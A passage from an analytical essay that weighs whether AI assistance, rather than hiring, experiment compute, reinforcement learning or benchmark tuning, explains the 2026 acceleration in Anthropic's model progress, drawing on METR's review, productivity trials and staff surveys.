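The supply of chips has not surged either. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, more slowly than during a surge in 2023, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. Total AI chip capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*.

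But a single company's compute can grow faster than the world's supply if the company takes a larger share. Epoch AI points out that the leading AI companies do not use most of the world's AI compute, and that Anthropic and OpenAI have been expanding their compute faster than the world total. Within a few years, they may hold so much that chip production limits their growth. Until then, Anthropic could increase its training compute faster without any change in the world's supply, so only its internal records can rule this out.

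### Was Mythos Preview simply a bigger model?

Some observers suspected that one exceptionally large model had produced the speedup. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an essay from spring 2026, estimates by eye from Anthropic's graph that the AECI rose from about 153 to about 161 in the two months between Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, a gain that had previously taken about six months. The essay suggests that Anthropic may have trained Mythos with more compute than its usual trend implied, since leaked information placed the model in a new tier, larger than Opus. If so, progress might slow again once compute returned to trend. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* likewise warns that Mythos might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic could not sustain.

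Training Mythos Preview with about three times the expected compute would explain why it scored about 5.8 points above Anthropic's old trend line. This assumes that Anthropic's effective compute had been doubling four times a year, as in the invented companies. Anthropic's baseline rate was about 15 points a year, so each doubling would be worth nearly 4 points, and the whole gap would take about one and a half doublings.

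The evidence that Anthropic did this is thin. The essay quotes a guess by Ryan Greenblatt, based on Anthropic's overall supply of compute, that training Mythos took around 10^27 arithmetic operations. The essay acknowledges that this is roughly what Epoch AI's long-run trend predicts, so by this guess Mythos was not unusually large. But the guess could easily be wrong by a factor of three. Mythos could also have been above Anthropic's own trend without being above the industry's, and the essay reports finding no reliable compute estimates for Anthropic's recent models.

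METR's finding may not rule out a single jump in compute. dprkay first took the sentence about training compute to explain why METR's trend line has no jump at Mythos, but then thought it could mean only that training compute was not doubling faster than before. In that case, Anthropic could have trained one unusually large model and then returned to its normal growth. The sentence can be read either way.

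The later internal models are better evidence against this explanation. The essay reports that Anthropic had fitted a line that bends at Claude Opus 4.5 and found a new slope of 28.8 points a year, 1.86 times the old one. This result depended heavily on Mythos because there were so few models after the bend. If Mythos had been an outlier, newer models should have lowered the slope considerably, but METR included them and still found a slope 1.9 times the old one. To keep the slope that steep through compute alone, Anthropic would have needed training compute to keep growing faster than before, which METR's finding excludes on either reading.

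In a public result from after METR's visit, Bogaart and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher on the ordinary ECI than the earlier trend for reasoning models predicted. This does not suggest a return to the old pace either.

Training compute may also explain why Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, fell back almost to the old trend line. dprkay reasons that if better methods made Mythos so good, they would have improved Opus 4.7 too, unless Anthropic trained it with relatively little compute. Mythos might then be on the compute trend, with Opus 4.7 and 4.8 well below it. If so, the growth rate of Anthropic's training compute depends on which models are compared, and the sentence dprkay quotes does not specify them.

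### What the finding does not cover

Training is only one use of a company's chips. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute and uses 20 for training, 20 for experiments and 60 for serving customers. A year later it has 400 units and uses 80 for training, 160 for experiments and 160 for customers. Its total and training compute have both quadrupled, as they do every year, but its experiment compute has grown eightfold. Its researchers can run twice as many experiments as they could have if every use had grown equally, and you couldn't detect this change from the company's training compute or total spending.

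METR's public statements do not seem to exclude such a shift at Anthropic. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, reports that Tadepalli found only two statements in METR's report that bear on experiment compute. One is the finding about training compute, and the other is that METR saw no significant bottleneck in experiment compute over the next twelve months. Tadepalli accepts the second statement but thinks it is true because Anthropic can add more experiment compute, which is compatible with rapid growth in the past year. The check on compute that Anthropic cancelled might not have helped, because it concerned the division between capability and safety work.

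Some readers have applied METR's finding more broadly than its wording allows. Davidson writes that "compute growth hasn't accelerated, only labour", without limiting this to training compute, and uses it against economists who expect a compute shortage to cancel most of the benefit of faster researchers. Anthropic's doubling is evidence against that view only if its experiment compute also kept growing at its old rate. If experiment compute grew faster, there may have been no shortage to overcome.

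Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will manage the risks of more capable models, has a threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. By Cotra's summary, the acceleration must plausibly come from AI automating research "rather than acceleration in compute or other inputs". Those inputs include compute for experiments, so METR's finding about training compute is not enough by itself to determine whether Anthropic has met the threshold.

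Researchers also use compute to run AI agents, which does not normally count as training compute either and can grow very quickly. dprkay reads a graph from OpenAI as showing that its researchers' spending on tokens doubled in about five weeks in summer 2026, reaching $7,500 a day for a researcher at the 90th percentile. Newer chips also run agents more efficiently. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for running agents grew 4.6 times while raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times. A company could therefore run many more agents even if its raw compute grew no faster than before. This gap in METR's finding matters less for the 80% estimate than the gap concerning experiments, because running agents is one of the main ways AI helps with research and can reasonably be counted as part of AI's contribution.

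Companies can also change how they divide training compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Suppose a company's total training compute quadruples from 100 units to 400, while the part used for reinforcement learning grows twentyfold, from 10 to 200. If reinforcement learning improves models more per unit of compute than pretraining does, the company's models will improve faster even if its total compute grows no faster than before.

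METR had the figures to detect such a shift, but it is unclear whether the quoted sentence refers to total training compute or to each stage separately. nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale reinforcement learning, which arrived later at Anthropic than at OpenAI, explains the break in late 2025. dprkay thinks reinforcement learning now takes up so much of training compute that its share may be unable to double again. Such a shift is therefore a more likely cause of the late 2025 speedup than of the October 2026 speedup, which METR's 80% describes.

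The reasoning behind METR's finding also assumes that each doubling of training compute adds about the same amount of progress, which may be false. Epoch AI suggests that much of the measured improvement in training efficiency may come from a few methods that work better at larger scales. Suppose a method makes small training runs 1.5 times as efficient and very large ones five times as efficient. A company whose training compute quadrupled every year would speed up as its runs became large enough to benefit, even with no help from AI. The speedup would depend on the growth in compute, even though that growth was no faster than before.

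## What causes other than AI could have contributed?

METR estimates that AI caused 80% of the October 2026 acceleration, which leaves about a fifth for other causes. Faster growth in training compute has been ruled out. Three of the main remaining candidates would have made Anthropic's models improve faster: hiring, more experiment compute, and easy early gains from reinforcement learning. The other two, closer tuning to benchmarks and an unusually slow baseline period, would only make the measured speedup larger than the real one.

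### More researchers

A larger research staff can test more ideas at once. Brinsa reports that one Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor behind the speedup, but Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much AI had contributed. Anthropic gave METR its staffing data, but there are no public figures for the growth of its research staff.

Hiring can cause an acceleration only if it outpaces the old hiring trend. Cotra assumes, but does not show, that Anthropic's human workforce is still growing at about its old rate.

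Greenblatt's formula, labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, gives a rough estimate of how much of the speedup hiring could explain. This estimate assumes that better methods normally supply half of a company's progress and training compute supplies the rest. A company with 50% more researchers than on its old hiring trend would then improve its methods 25% faster and its models about 12% faster. To reach 1.9 times its old pace through hiring alone, it would need about 6.5 times as many researchers as on the old trend.

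Even this probably overstates what hiring can do, because the formula treats ten people as equal to one person working ten times as fast. Cotra points out that a team of ten gets less than ten times as much done per hour as one person, and doubts that Anthropic could have sped up this much by hiring any number of people. But headcount doesn't measure the quality of hires. A few exceptional researchers, or a group that brought a useful method from a competitor, could speed up progress while barely changing headcount.

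### More experiment compute

By the same formula, a company that doubles its experiment compute relative to the old trend improves its methods about 37% faster and its models about 18% faster. That increase would account for all of the 0.18 that METR's estimate leaves for causes other than AI. Quadrupling experiment compute would add about 0.43, nearly half of the total acceleration. If experiment compute counts as a separate cause, METR's 80% estimate therefore holds only if Anthropic has not expanded it far beyond the old trend.

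Tadepalli argues that Anthropic probably did expand its experiment compute, but infers this from the company's incentives, not its records. The 55-to-45 split of credit between AI and experiment compute assumes that each extra unit of compute costs the same as the last. Under that assumption, the company does best by expanding experiment compute as much as AI speeds up its researchers. According to Barlark's summary, applying the split to METR's 80% gives 44% to AI and 36% to experiment compute, and leaves 20% unexplained.

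Tadepalli acknowledges that the assumption of constant cost is the weak point. To get more compute for experiments, Anthropic has to buy more chips or take them from training and customers, and each further unit may cost more. If AI makes researchers four times as productive but the company expands experiment compute by only 50%, AI gets about 80% of the combined credit for AI and extra compute. Tadepalli calculates that the cost of extra compute would have to rise about 2.5 times with every doubling for the expansion to be this small. Slow decisions could have the same effect, but Tadepalli finds it hard to believe that a leading AI company would have adjusted so little after a year.

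One researcher told METR that they were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute" and no longer on code. This supports the view that extra compute had become more valuable, but it doesn't show that researchers got more of it, because they would say the same thing in a severe shortage.

Better data may come. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three things for the public to track, including compute allocation. According to Globaia, a website that charts AI trends, the first figures cover only one week in July and show the share of compute that went to safety. Testing Tadepalli's argument would require monthly figures for experiment compute, starting before October 2025.

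### Reinforcement learning as a young method

Companies at first used only a small part of their training compute for reinforcement learning, so they could multiply that part many times without raising the total much. This growth cannot continue for long. Suppose a company already uses half of its training compute, 200 units out of 400, for reinforcement learning. If the total quadruples to 1,600, reinforcement learning can grow at most eightfold, even if it takes every unit. After that, it can grow only as fast as the total.

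The gains can be large while they last. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on METR's measure of task length, reports that the length of tasks models can complete was growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, or roughly twice as many doublings a year. The essay predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizable part of compute spending.

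A late start on reinforcement learning could therefore have doubled Anthropic's pace in late 2025 without much help from AI, and nostalgebraist suspects it did. But Anthropic had already released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025. It scored 7.5 points higher on Epoch AI's index than Anthropic's best model of four months earlier. So the baseline already includes some of the gain from reinforcement learning, which leaves less of it to explain the later speedup.

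### Benchmark tuning

A company can raise its benchmark scores by training models on tasks that resemble the tests, even if the models never see the actual questions. The scores then improve faster than the models' general usefulness.

Tuning would exaggerate the acceleration only if it had increased. Anthropic's AECI now gains 29 points a year, up from 15, which is an acceleration by a factor of 1.9. If new tuning supplied 3 of the 29 points, the real factor was about 1.7. If tuning supplied 3 points a year in both periods, the real factor was higher, at about 2.2. Tuning would have to supply about 14 of the recent points, and none of the earlier ones, to explain the whole speedup.

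There is no public estimate of how much Anthropic's tuning changed. METR's doubts about tuning concern Anthropic's competitors, whose scores may distort the 1.4 figure for all developers. But Globaia reports that METR thought this figure was closer to the truth if Anthropic trailed the leading companies in 2025.

### A slow baseline

Anthropic did fall behind for part of 2025. The scores in this table come from Epoch AI, and the last column gives the pace since the model in the row above.

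| Model | Release | Score | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.6 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (second version) | October 2024 | 134.1 | 12 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 141.6 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 143.8 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 149.9 | 20 |

Most of these scores are uncertain by about three points or more in either direction, so they give only a very rough estimate of the pace over a few months. But Anthropic's progress in late 2025 looks no faster than in the winter before. Some of the apparent acceleration may have been a recovery from a slow spring and summer.

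Catching up is also easier than leading, because a company that is behind can adopt methods that others have already shown to work. When Opus 4.5 came out, it was about 4 points behind Google's Gemini 3 Pro. A year later, Claude Fable 5.2 set the record at 174. Over that year, Anthropic's best score rose by about 24 points, while the best score from any company rose by about 20. By this comparison, closing the gap accounts for about a sixth of Anthropic's gain.

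The industry's best score had been rising by about 15 points a year, so a gain of 20 is about 1.33 times the earlier rate, close to METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers. This is only a rough check, because Epoch AI re-estimates the whole index as it adds models and benchmarks, which can shift older scores by a few points. Catching up also cannot explain any progress Anthropic made after it took the lead.

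### The speedup of 2024

AI progress had already sped up once before AI could have helped researchers much. Epoch AI found that the best score on the public index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. METR's time horizon shows a smaller acceleration of 40% in October 2024. Epoch AI links the change to reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning. It also warns that scores from before 2023 are highly uncertain.

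AI assistance probably did not cause that speedup. In a February update, METR (2026) repeated its finding that open-source developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with the AI tools of early 2025. The tools of 2024 were even weaker. Progress can therefore nearly double in speed with little help from AI, so the size of Anthropic's later speedup is not by itself evidence that AI caused it.

A sceptic can also argue that AI companies are still getting temporary gains from methods that started at a very small scale. Besides reinforcement learning, these include letting models compute for longer before they answer and paying experts to write training data. Each method raises scores quickly while it is cheap to expand, then more slowly once it takes up a large part of the budget. If some of these gains were still arriving in 2026, METR could have mistaken them for the effect of AI.

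But the comparison already allows for most of the 2024 speedup, because METR's baseline period began in March 2024. Anthropic's recent pace is nearly twice the pace of that period, when reasoning models were already arriving. A sceptic would therefore have to show that there was a second burst of easy gains, or that Anthropic got the first one unusually late. Anthropic's slow months in 2025 make a late burst plausible for the end of that year, but it is less plausible that such gains would still be the main cause a year later.

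### Why METR's answer depends on the date

According to Brinsa, METR named AI as the likely main cause only for October 2026 and thought other causes had probably mattered a great deal at the end of 2025.

Estimates of how much AI was helping fit this order. With the tools of late 2025, developers who had taken part in METR's earlier study finished tasks in about 18% less time, and newly recruited developers in about 4% less, though neither result ruled out a slowdown. METR thought the true benefit could be much higher among the developers and tasks missing from the experiment. In spring 2026, Greenblatt's best guess in the Redwood Research essay was that AI made Anthropic's staff about 1.55 times as fast. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* estimates that a gain of about this size would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast.

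For the second quarter of 2026, Kwa (2026) of METR estimated that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output at Anthropic. Kwa started from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024, and assumed that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion. These estimates cover different people and use different methods, so they cannot show how quickly AI's help grew, but they make it unlikely that AI was already the main cause in late 2025.

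The order METR describes would arise if one-off gains faded while AI's help grew. Suppose a company moves at 1.9 times its old pace all year. At first, reinforcement learning, catching up and other one-off gains add 0.7 and AI adds 0.2. By the end of the year, the one-off gains add 0.18 and AI adds 0.72. A graph of the company's scores would show a straight line even though the main cause had changed. The two changes would be unlikely to cancel out exactly, but a small dip or rise would be hard to see in scores as noisy as Anthropic's.

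The one-off gains may still have been arriving in October 2026, and AI may have added much less than METR thinks. Monthly records of research staff, experiment compute and reinforcement learning could help test this. If all three had returned to their old growth rates by the summer and the models kept improving at the faster pace, AI would be the most likely remaining cause. METR would need a stronger argument for its 80% estimate if any of the three was still growing unusually fast.

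Pretraining results would provide another test. A model's performance straight after pretraining doesn't depend on later reinforcement learning or later training on benchmark-like tasks. If pretraining methods also began to improve faster in 2026, those two explanations could not account for the whole speedup, although hiring and experiment compute still might. METR saw pretraining data, but Cotra writes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for thinking that AI had become the main cause.

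### Can hiring be separated from AI use?

Even complete staffing records would not show how much of the speedup came from hiring. If a company doubles its research staff while AI doubles what each person can do, its research labour quadruples. With only one of these changes, it would have doubled, so half of the final output can be attributed to either one. When causes multiply like this, the share credited to each depends on which is counted first.

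AI also changes how much a new researcher contributes. Someone who can direct several AI agents may add far more than a new hire did in 2024, and AI can help newcomers learn an unfamiliar codebase. But AI may do the routine work that junior staff used to do, so the next hire would add less. A company may also hire more people because AI has made each of them more productive. We would then have to choose whether to credit those hires to AI, and the same choice arises with experiment compute.

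Anthropic could still measure separately how fast its present staff would work without AI and how fast a smaller staff would work with it. To measure the effect of AI, it could withhold AI from randomly chosen tasks, though this would underestimate the effect if staff kept the tasks that AI helps with most out of the experiment. To measure the effect of hiring, it could compare teams that grew at different rates, but this is less reliable because managers may add people where progress is already fast. The effects of AI and hiring would not add up to the total speedup. Losing the new staff and losing AI could each slow Anthropic greatly, so the researcher who credited hiring and a colleague who credited AI could both be largely right.

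## What evidence points to AI use as the main cause?

Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the October speedup, so outsiders must rely on less direct evidence. That evidence is strongest on how much of Anthropic's work Claude now does, weaker on whether this speeds up research, and weakest on by how much.

### How much of the work Claude does

The strongest evidence comes from Anthropic's own records, because they measure work rather than people's impressions of it. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from Anthropic, tracks how many lines of code each engineer merged into the company's codebase per day. The number stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and climbed more steeply in 2026, when Claude began to work for longer on its own. By the second quarter of 2026, it was eight times the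 2024 level. Claude's share of the merged code rose from a few percent before February 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026.

The 80% figure covers only code merged for production use. Anthropic's leaders have publicly estimated Claude's share at 90% or more, but their estimate also includes scripts and experimental code.

Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, according to Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026). Anthropic published the estimate in its September post on measuring the pace of AI development. It used its own models to rate the work, and people still supervised what Claude led.

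This 26% is a share of the work, while METR's 80% is a share of the extra speed, so the two figures don't conflict. If the work that Claude leads took no human time, and Claude gave no help with the other 74%, the same staff could do about 1.35 times as much work as before. The real gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, if Claude leads many projects that nobody would otherwise have bothered with.

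The timing of these changes fits METR's view that other causes mattered in late 2025 and AI mattered most by October 2026. Claude led almost no research in February and about a quarter of it in August. On the most open-ended coding tasks, Claude's success rate without corrections rose from 26% to 76% in the six months to May. However, Anthropic used a Claude model to judge success, and the mix of tasks may have changed.

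But Anthropic's progress has not closely followed its use of AI. Code per engineer grew eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, while the pace of improvement in published benchmark scores has not increased nearly as much. Better research takes months to reach a finished model, so part of the effect may not have appeared yet. Alternatively, most of the extra code may add little to the models.

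### Why code volume overstates output

Anthropic calls the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain, because counting lines of code measures quantity, not quality. Many of its staff did think the quality of Claude's code had improved, from worse than human code in late 2025 to about as good by mid-2026.

A bigger problem is that researchers do much more than write code. Suppose a researcher in 2024 spent 40% of the week on coding and 60% on reading results, attending meetings and deciding what to try next. If AI did all the coding instantly and left everything else unchanged, the researcher would finish 1.67 times as many projects. Code output would rise by the same factor if each project needed as much code as before. For it to rise eightfold, each project would need nearly five times as much code. Some of this extra code might be useful, such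 as better tests or tools, but the researcher did not think it worth writing in 2024, so each line is probably worth less than the lines they did write.

One of Anthropic's examples shows that time saved can differ greatly from value gained. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of software errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same, so the fixes would count as four years saved in one month. But Anthropic lists them among work that would not have happened without Claude, so nobody was spared four years of work. The fixes made the company's software more reliable, but they may have done little for its next model's capabilities.

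If the extra lines are worth much less than the earlier ones, Kwa's estimate that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output is too high.

### From faster coding to more experiments

METR's interviews offer some evidence on whether faster coding leads to more research. Brinsa reports that one researcher told METR that staff used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to code, and that with AI they now tried far more ideas. An employee quoted in Anthropic's June essay similarly says that people still come up with the ideas, but models can implement, test and evaluate them about ten times as fast as before.

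The researcher's remark is the most informative public statement about how AI could be causing the speedup. Anthropic's methods improve when researchers find ideas that work, and they should find more of these by testing more ideas. But the gain is probably smaller than the increase in experiments, because researchers presumably used to skip the ideas that looked least promising.

Suppose a team has ten ideas, three with a 30% chance of working and seven with a 10% chance. When coding is slow, the team tests only the best three and finds 0.9 improvements on average. When coding is fast, it tests all ten and finds 1.6 on average. The team runs 3.3 times as many experiments but finds only 1.8 times as many improvements. If the experiments are all the same size, it also needs 3.3 times as much compute.

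One remark from about fifteen interviews cannot show how common this change was at Anthropic, and another researcher thought hiring had mattered more. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, said publicly that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He agreed that AI was speeding up research but found it hard to say exactly how much.

### How fast Anthropic's staff think they are

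The largest public number comes from the weakest evidence, informal polls that Anthropic's staff answered in October 2026 by reacting with emoji on Slack, a workplace chat service. Brinsa reports that on average they thought the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated the answers as very loose evidence. The polls measure what people believe about their own speed, and METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving only about twice as fast as before.

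In March, Anthropic had asked 130 people from its research teams a more careful question: how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with what they would have produced without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. The two polls covered different models and different measures of productivity, so they don't show that AI's help tripled between March and October. The October figure may also be a mean, which a few very high answers can raise.

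People can sincerely answer 12 even if they work less than twice as fast. Suppose AI does half of someone's tasks 23 times as fast and doesn't help with the other half. The average of the two speedups, 23 and 1, is 12. But if each half used to take 20 hours a week, the first now takes about 52 minutes and the second still takes 20 hours. The person finishes the same work in just under 21 hours instead of 40, which is about 1.9 times as fast.

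Anthropic expected the true gain in March to be somewhat below the fourfold estimate. In an essay that spring, Redwood Research called a fourfold gain across everything an employee does very unlikely.

### What happened when METR tested such beliefs

METR's early 2025 trial is the best-known comparison between how fast people feel they work and how fast they actually work. In it, 16 experienced developers of large open-source projects, who had worked on their own project for five years on average, completed 246 real tasks. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. (These details come from a page about METR on the mathematics site 3Blue1Brown.) Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. Yet the developers estimated afterwards that AI had cut their time by 20%, according to METR's summary, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes.

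In terms of speed, the developers thought AI made them 1.25 times as fast, but it actually made them 0.84 times as fast, so they overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff made an error of the same size in October, their true speedup would be 8, not 12. That would still be very large, but nobody knows whether the error stays the same as the tools improve.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, using newer tools and 57 developers, of whom 10 had taken part in the first. They submitted more than 800 tasks, and METR again decided at random which ones they could use AI for. The gains it measured are unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants told METR in surveys that they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take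 two hours with AI and twenty without it.

Other problems made the results harder to interpret. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged more developers from taking part. Some participants left tasks unfinished when they couldn't use AI, and those who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. METR concluded that its estimate was probably a lower bound.

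The missing tasks could hide a large benefit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 20 hours by hand. AI cuts seven of them to 17 hours each and the other three to two hours each. If the developer submits only the first seven, the trial would measure a speedup of 1.18 times, while the speedup across all ten is 1.6 times. The trial would miss most of the benefit, but the full speedup would still be far less than 12 times.

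METR has also tried to estimate time savings without a trial. In February 2026, a METR researcher studied a month of transcripts from seven technical staff who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and used a language model to estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. METR (2026) acknowledges that this method probably overstated the savings, and that it had only 34 known task times to check the model's estimates against.

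### Working faster and producing more value

From February to April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and doctoral students, and 48 founders and managers. It asked about speed and value separately. For speed, it asked how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI. For value, it asked questions such as how long they would have needed to deliver equally valuable work without AI. The median answer was a factor of 3 for speed and between 1.4 and 2 for value, depending on the wording.

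METR expected this gap, because people use AI for tasks that would otherwise not be worth their time. A researcher might use it to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken days by hand but does little for the project. METR thinks value is a better measure than speed of how much someone contributes to AI research, but the Slack polls seem to have been about speed.

The table puts these results on one scale, where 1 means that AI makes no difference.

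| Study | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| METR trial, early 2025 | Speed, from recorded times | 0.84 |
| The same trial | Speed, as developers estimated it | 1.25 |
| METR trial, late 2025, returning developers | Speed, from recorded times | 1.22 |
| METR trial, late 2025, new developers | Speed, from recorded times | 1.04 |
| METR survey, spring 2026 | Value, as workers estimated it | 1.4–2 |
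| The same survey | Speed, as workers estimated it | 3 |
| Anthropic poll, March 2026 | Output, as staff estimated it | 4 |
| Anthropic Slack polls, October 2026 | Speed, as staff estimated it | 12 |

Every result above 1.22 comes from asking people. But the trials tested open-source developers using 2025 tools, so they cannot show that Anthropic's staff were wrong about a much stronger model a year later. Suppose the gain in value at Anthropic is about half to two-thirds of the speedup, as in METR's survey, and staff also overstate their speedup by a factor of 1.5. The 12-fold speedup would then mean a roughly 4- to 5-fold gain in value. This is only a guess, because neither correction is based on data from Anthropic's staff.

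METR looked more closely at seven people who had reported gains of at least tenfold on two or more of the value questions. It could see public results of two people's work and was confident that both had overstated their gains. It doubted that AI agents could do what another two described. A fifth person seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, though METR suspected that this had raised the quantity of their output more than its value. The other two had given too little detail to judge.

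Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded to the survey, and those who did may have had unusual experiences with AI. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Knowing about the 2025 trial may have made them more realistic, or led them to correct too far.

METR saw worse problems in Anthropic's internal surveys. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's February Risk Report, which argued, partly from a survey of staff who used Claude Opus 4.6, that the model posed very little risk of catastrophe from automated research. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because of its small sample, its framing, its coarse answer options and the known difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but because of other evidence.

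Anthropic used that survey to argue that its model could not yet automate research. The same weaknesses matter just as much when people cite staff polls to show that AI is speeding up research. METR also suspects that Anthropic's respondents estimate how long their current tasks would take without AI, including tasks they would never have started without it. Anthropic worded the March poll to try to prevent this, but concedes that many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question.

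### Can AI do the research alone?

METR found that AI still needed people to make major contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". According to Bot Mutiny, METR published no estimates of AI's share for individual stages of training, so outsiders cannot tell where AI helps most.

Anthropic's June essay describes a similar limit. It says Claude can already match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but is still far worse than they are at choosing which goals to pursue.

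Even the best models have trouble with some ordinary professional work. Epoch AI's publications page, *Our latest work*, describes a November test of six models on real tasks from its staff. None of the models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

Anthropic reports much better results on problems that people had defined in advance. In one study, Claude agents investigated whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week, while the agents closed 97% using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the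 problem and the scoring method. The result also did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

Anthropic also tests each new model by asking it to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns that the size of such a gain depends on how inefficient the original code is and would not carry over to real training runs. But the test shows that Claude can be far better than a person at a narrow research task with a clear measure of success.

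Choosing what to do next is harder. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a person had gone down an unhelpful path, and asked Claude models what they would have done instead. A Claude model that could see how the session turned out judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the person's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for Claude Opus 4.5. At another 127 moments, where the person had made a good choice, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. Researchers who ask Claude for a second opinion could therefore avoid some mistakes, but if they always followed its advice, they would also abandon many good choices.

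### How AI can help so much and still need supervision

An AI model that makes occasional mistakes can save a researcher a lot of time even if it fails at most long projects. Suppose a project has 20 steps that each take a person one day, and the model gets each step right 95% of the time. Working alone, it completes only 36% of projects without a mistake, and one mistake can ruin every later step.

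Now suppose a researcher checks each step for an hour and redoes the wrong ones by hand. The checks take 20 hours, or two and a half working days, and on average one step needs redoing, which takes another day. The project takes three and a half days of the researcher's time instead of 20, so the researcher works 5.7 times as fast, even though the same AI model fails at nearly two-thirds of projects when it works alone.

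METR's findings of weak autonomy and a large speedup are therefore compatible. But having to check the AI's work is one reason the speedup may be smaller than the amount of AI-written code suggests. If each check in the example takes half a day instead of an hour, the researcher spends 11 days on the project and works only 1.8 times as fast.

Anthropic says human code review has already become a bottleneck. Claude now checks every proposed change as well, but people are still needed. Anthropic found that an automated Claude review would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

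## How much faster would researchers have to work to produce this speedup?

If AI caused most of a doubling in the speed at which Anthropic's models improve, as METR's figures suggest, it must have made Anthropic's researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra estimates that AI made them roughly ten times as fast, which is close to the 12-fold speedup that staff reported in October.

Cotra's figure of ten is for labour uplift, which is how many times faster researchers would have to do everything, from typing to thinking, to achieve without AI what they now achieve with it.

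### From faster models to faster methods

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, so the growth rates of the two add. Let f be the fraction of baseline growth that came from training compute. If training compute keeps growing as before and methods improve m times as fast, the overall pace is f + (1 − f)m times the baseline. For the pace to double, m must equal (2 − f)/(1 − f). Methods would therefore have to improve 2.5 times as fast if training compute supplied a third of baseline growth, and 3 times as fast if it supplied half.

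Cotra gives the same range, 2.5 to 3, then widens it to between 2 and 3 to allow for doubt about METR's figures. This estimate relies on METR's finding that training compute did not grow faster than before. It also depends on Anthropic's value of f, which is not public. If training compute supplied two-thirds of baseline growth, methods would have to improve four times as fast.

### From faster methods to faster researchers

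Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, so making them work faster speeds up their research by a smaller factor. Cotra represents this with a Cobb-Douglas function, a formula economists use when output depends on more than one input. The speed of progress in methods is labour^a × (experiment compute)^(1 − a), where a is a number between 0 and 1. Doubling both inputs doubles the output, but doubling labour alone multiplies it by 2^a, which is less than 2.

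Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally, which makes both exponents one half. An exponent of one half means a square root, so researchers who work four times as fast improve methods only twice as fast. To find the labour uplift, Cotra squares the speedup in methods, so a range of 2 to 3 for methods becomes 4 to 9 for labour.

### When ideas become harder to find

By Cotra's reasoning, an uplift of 4 to 9 would have been enough when the speedup began, but not several months later, because each improvement takes more work to find than the last. Hiring and growth in compute made up for this in the baseline period. Now researchers are using up the easy ideas faster, while Cotra assumes the human workforce still grows at about its old rate, so AI's uplift has to keep rising to maintain the new pace. Cotra therefore raises the estimate to "maybe" ten, and adds that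 substantially more or less is plausible.

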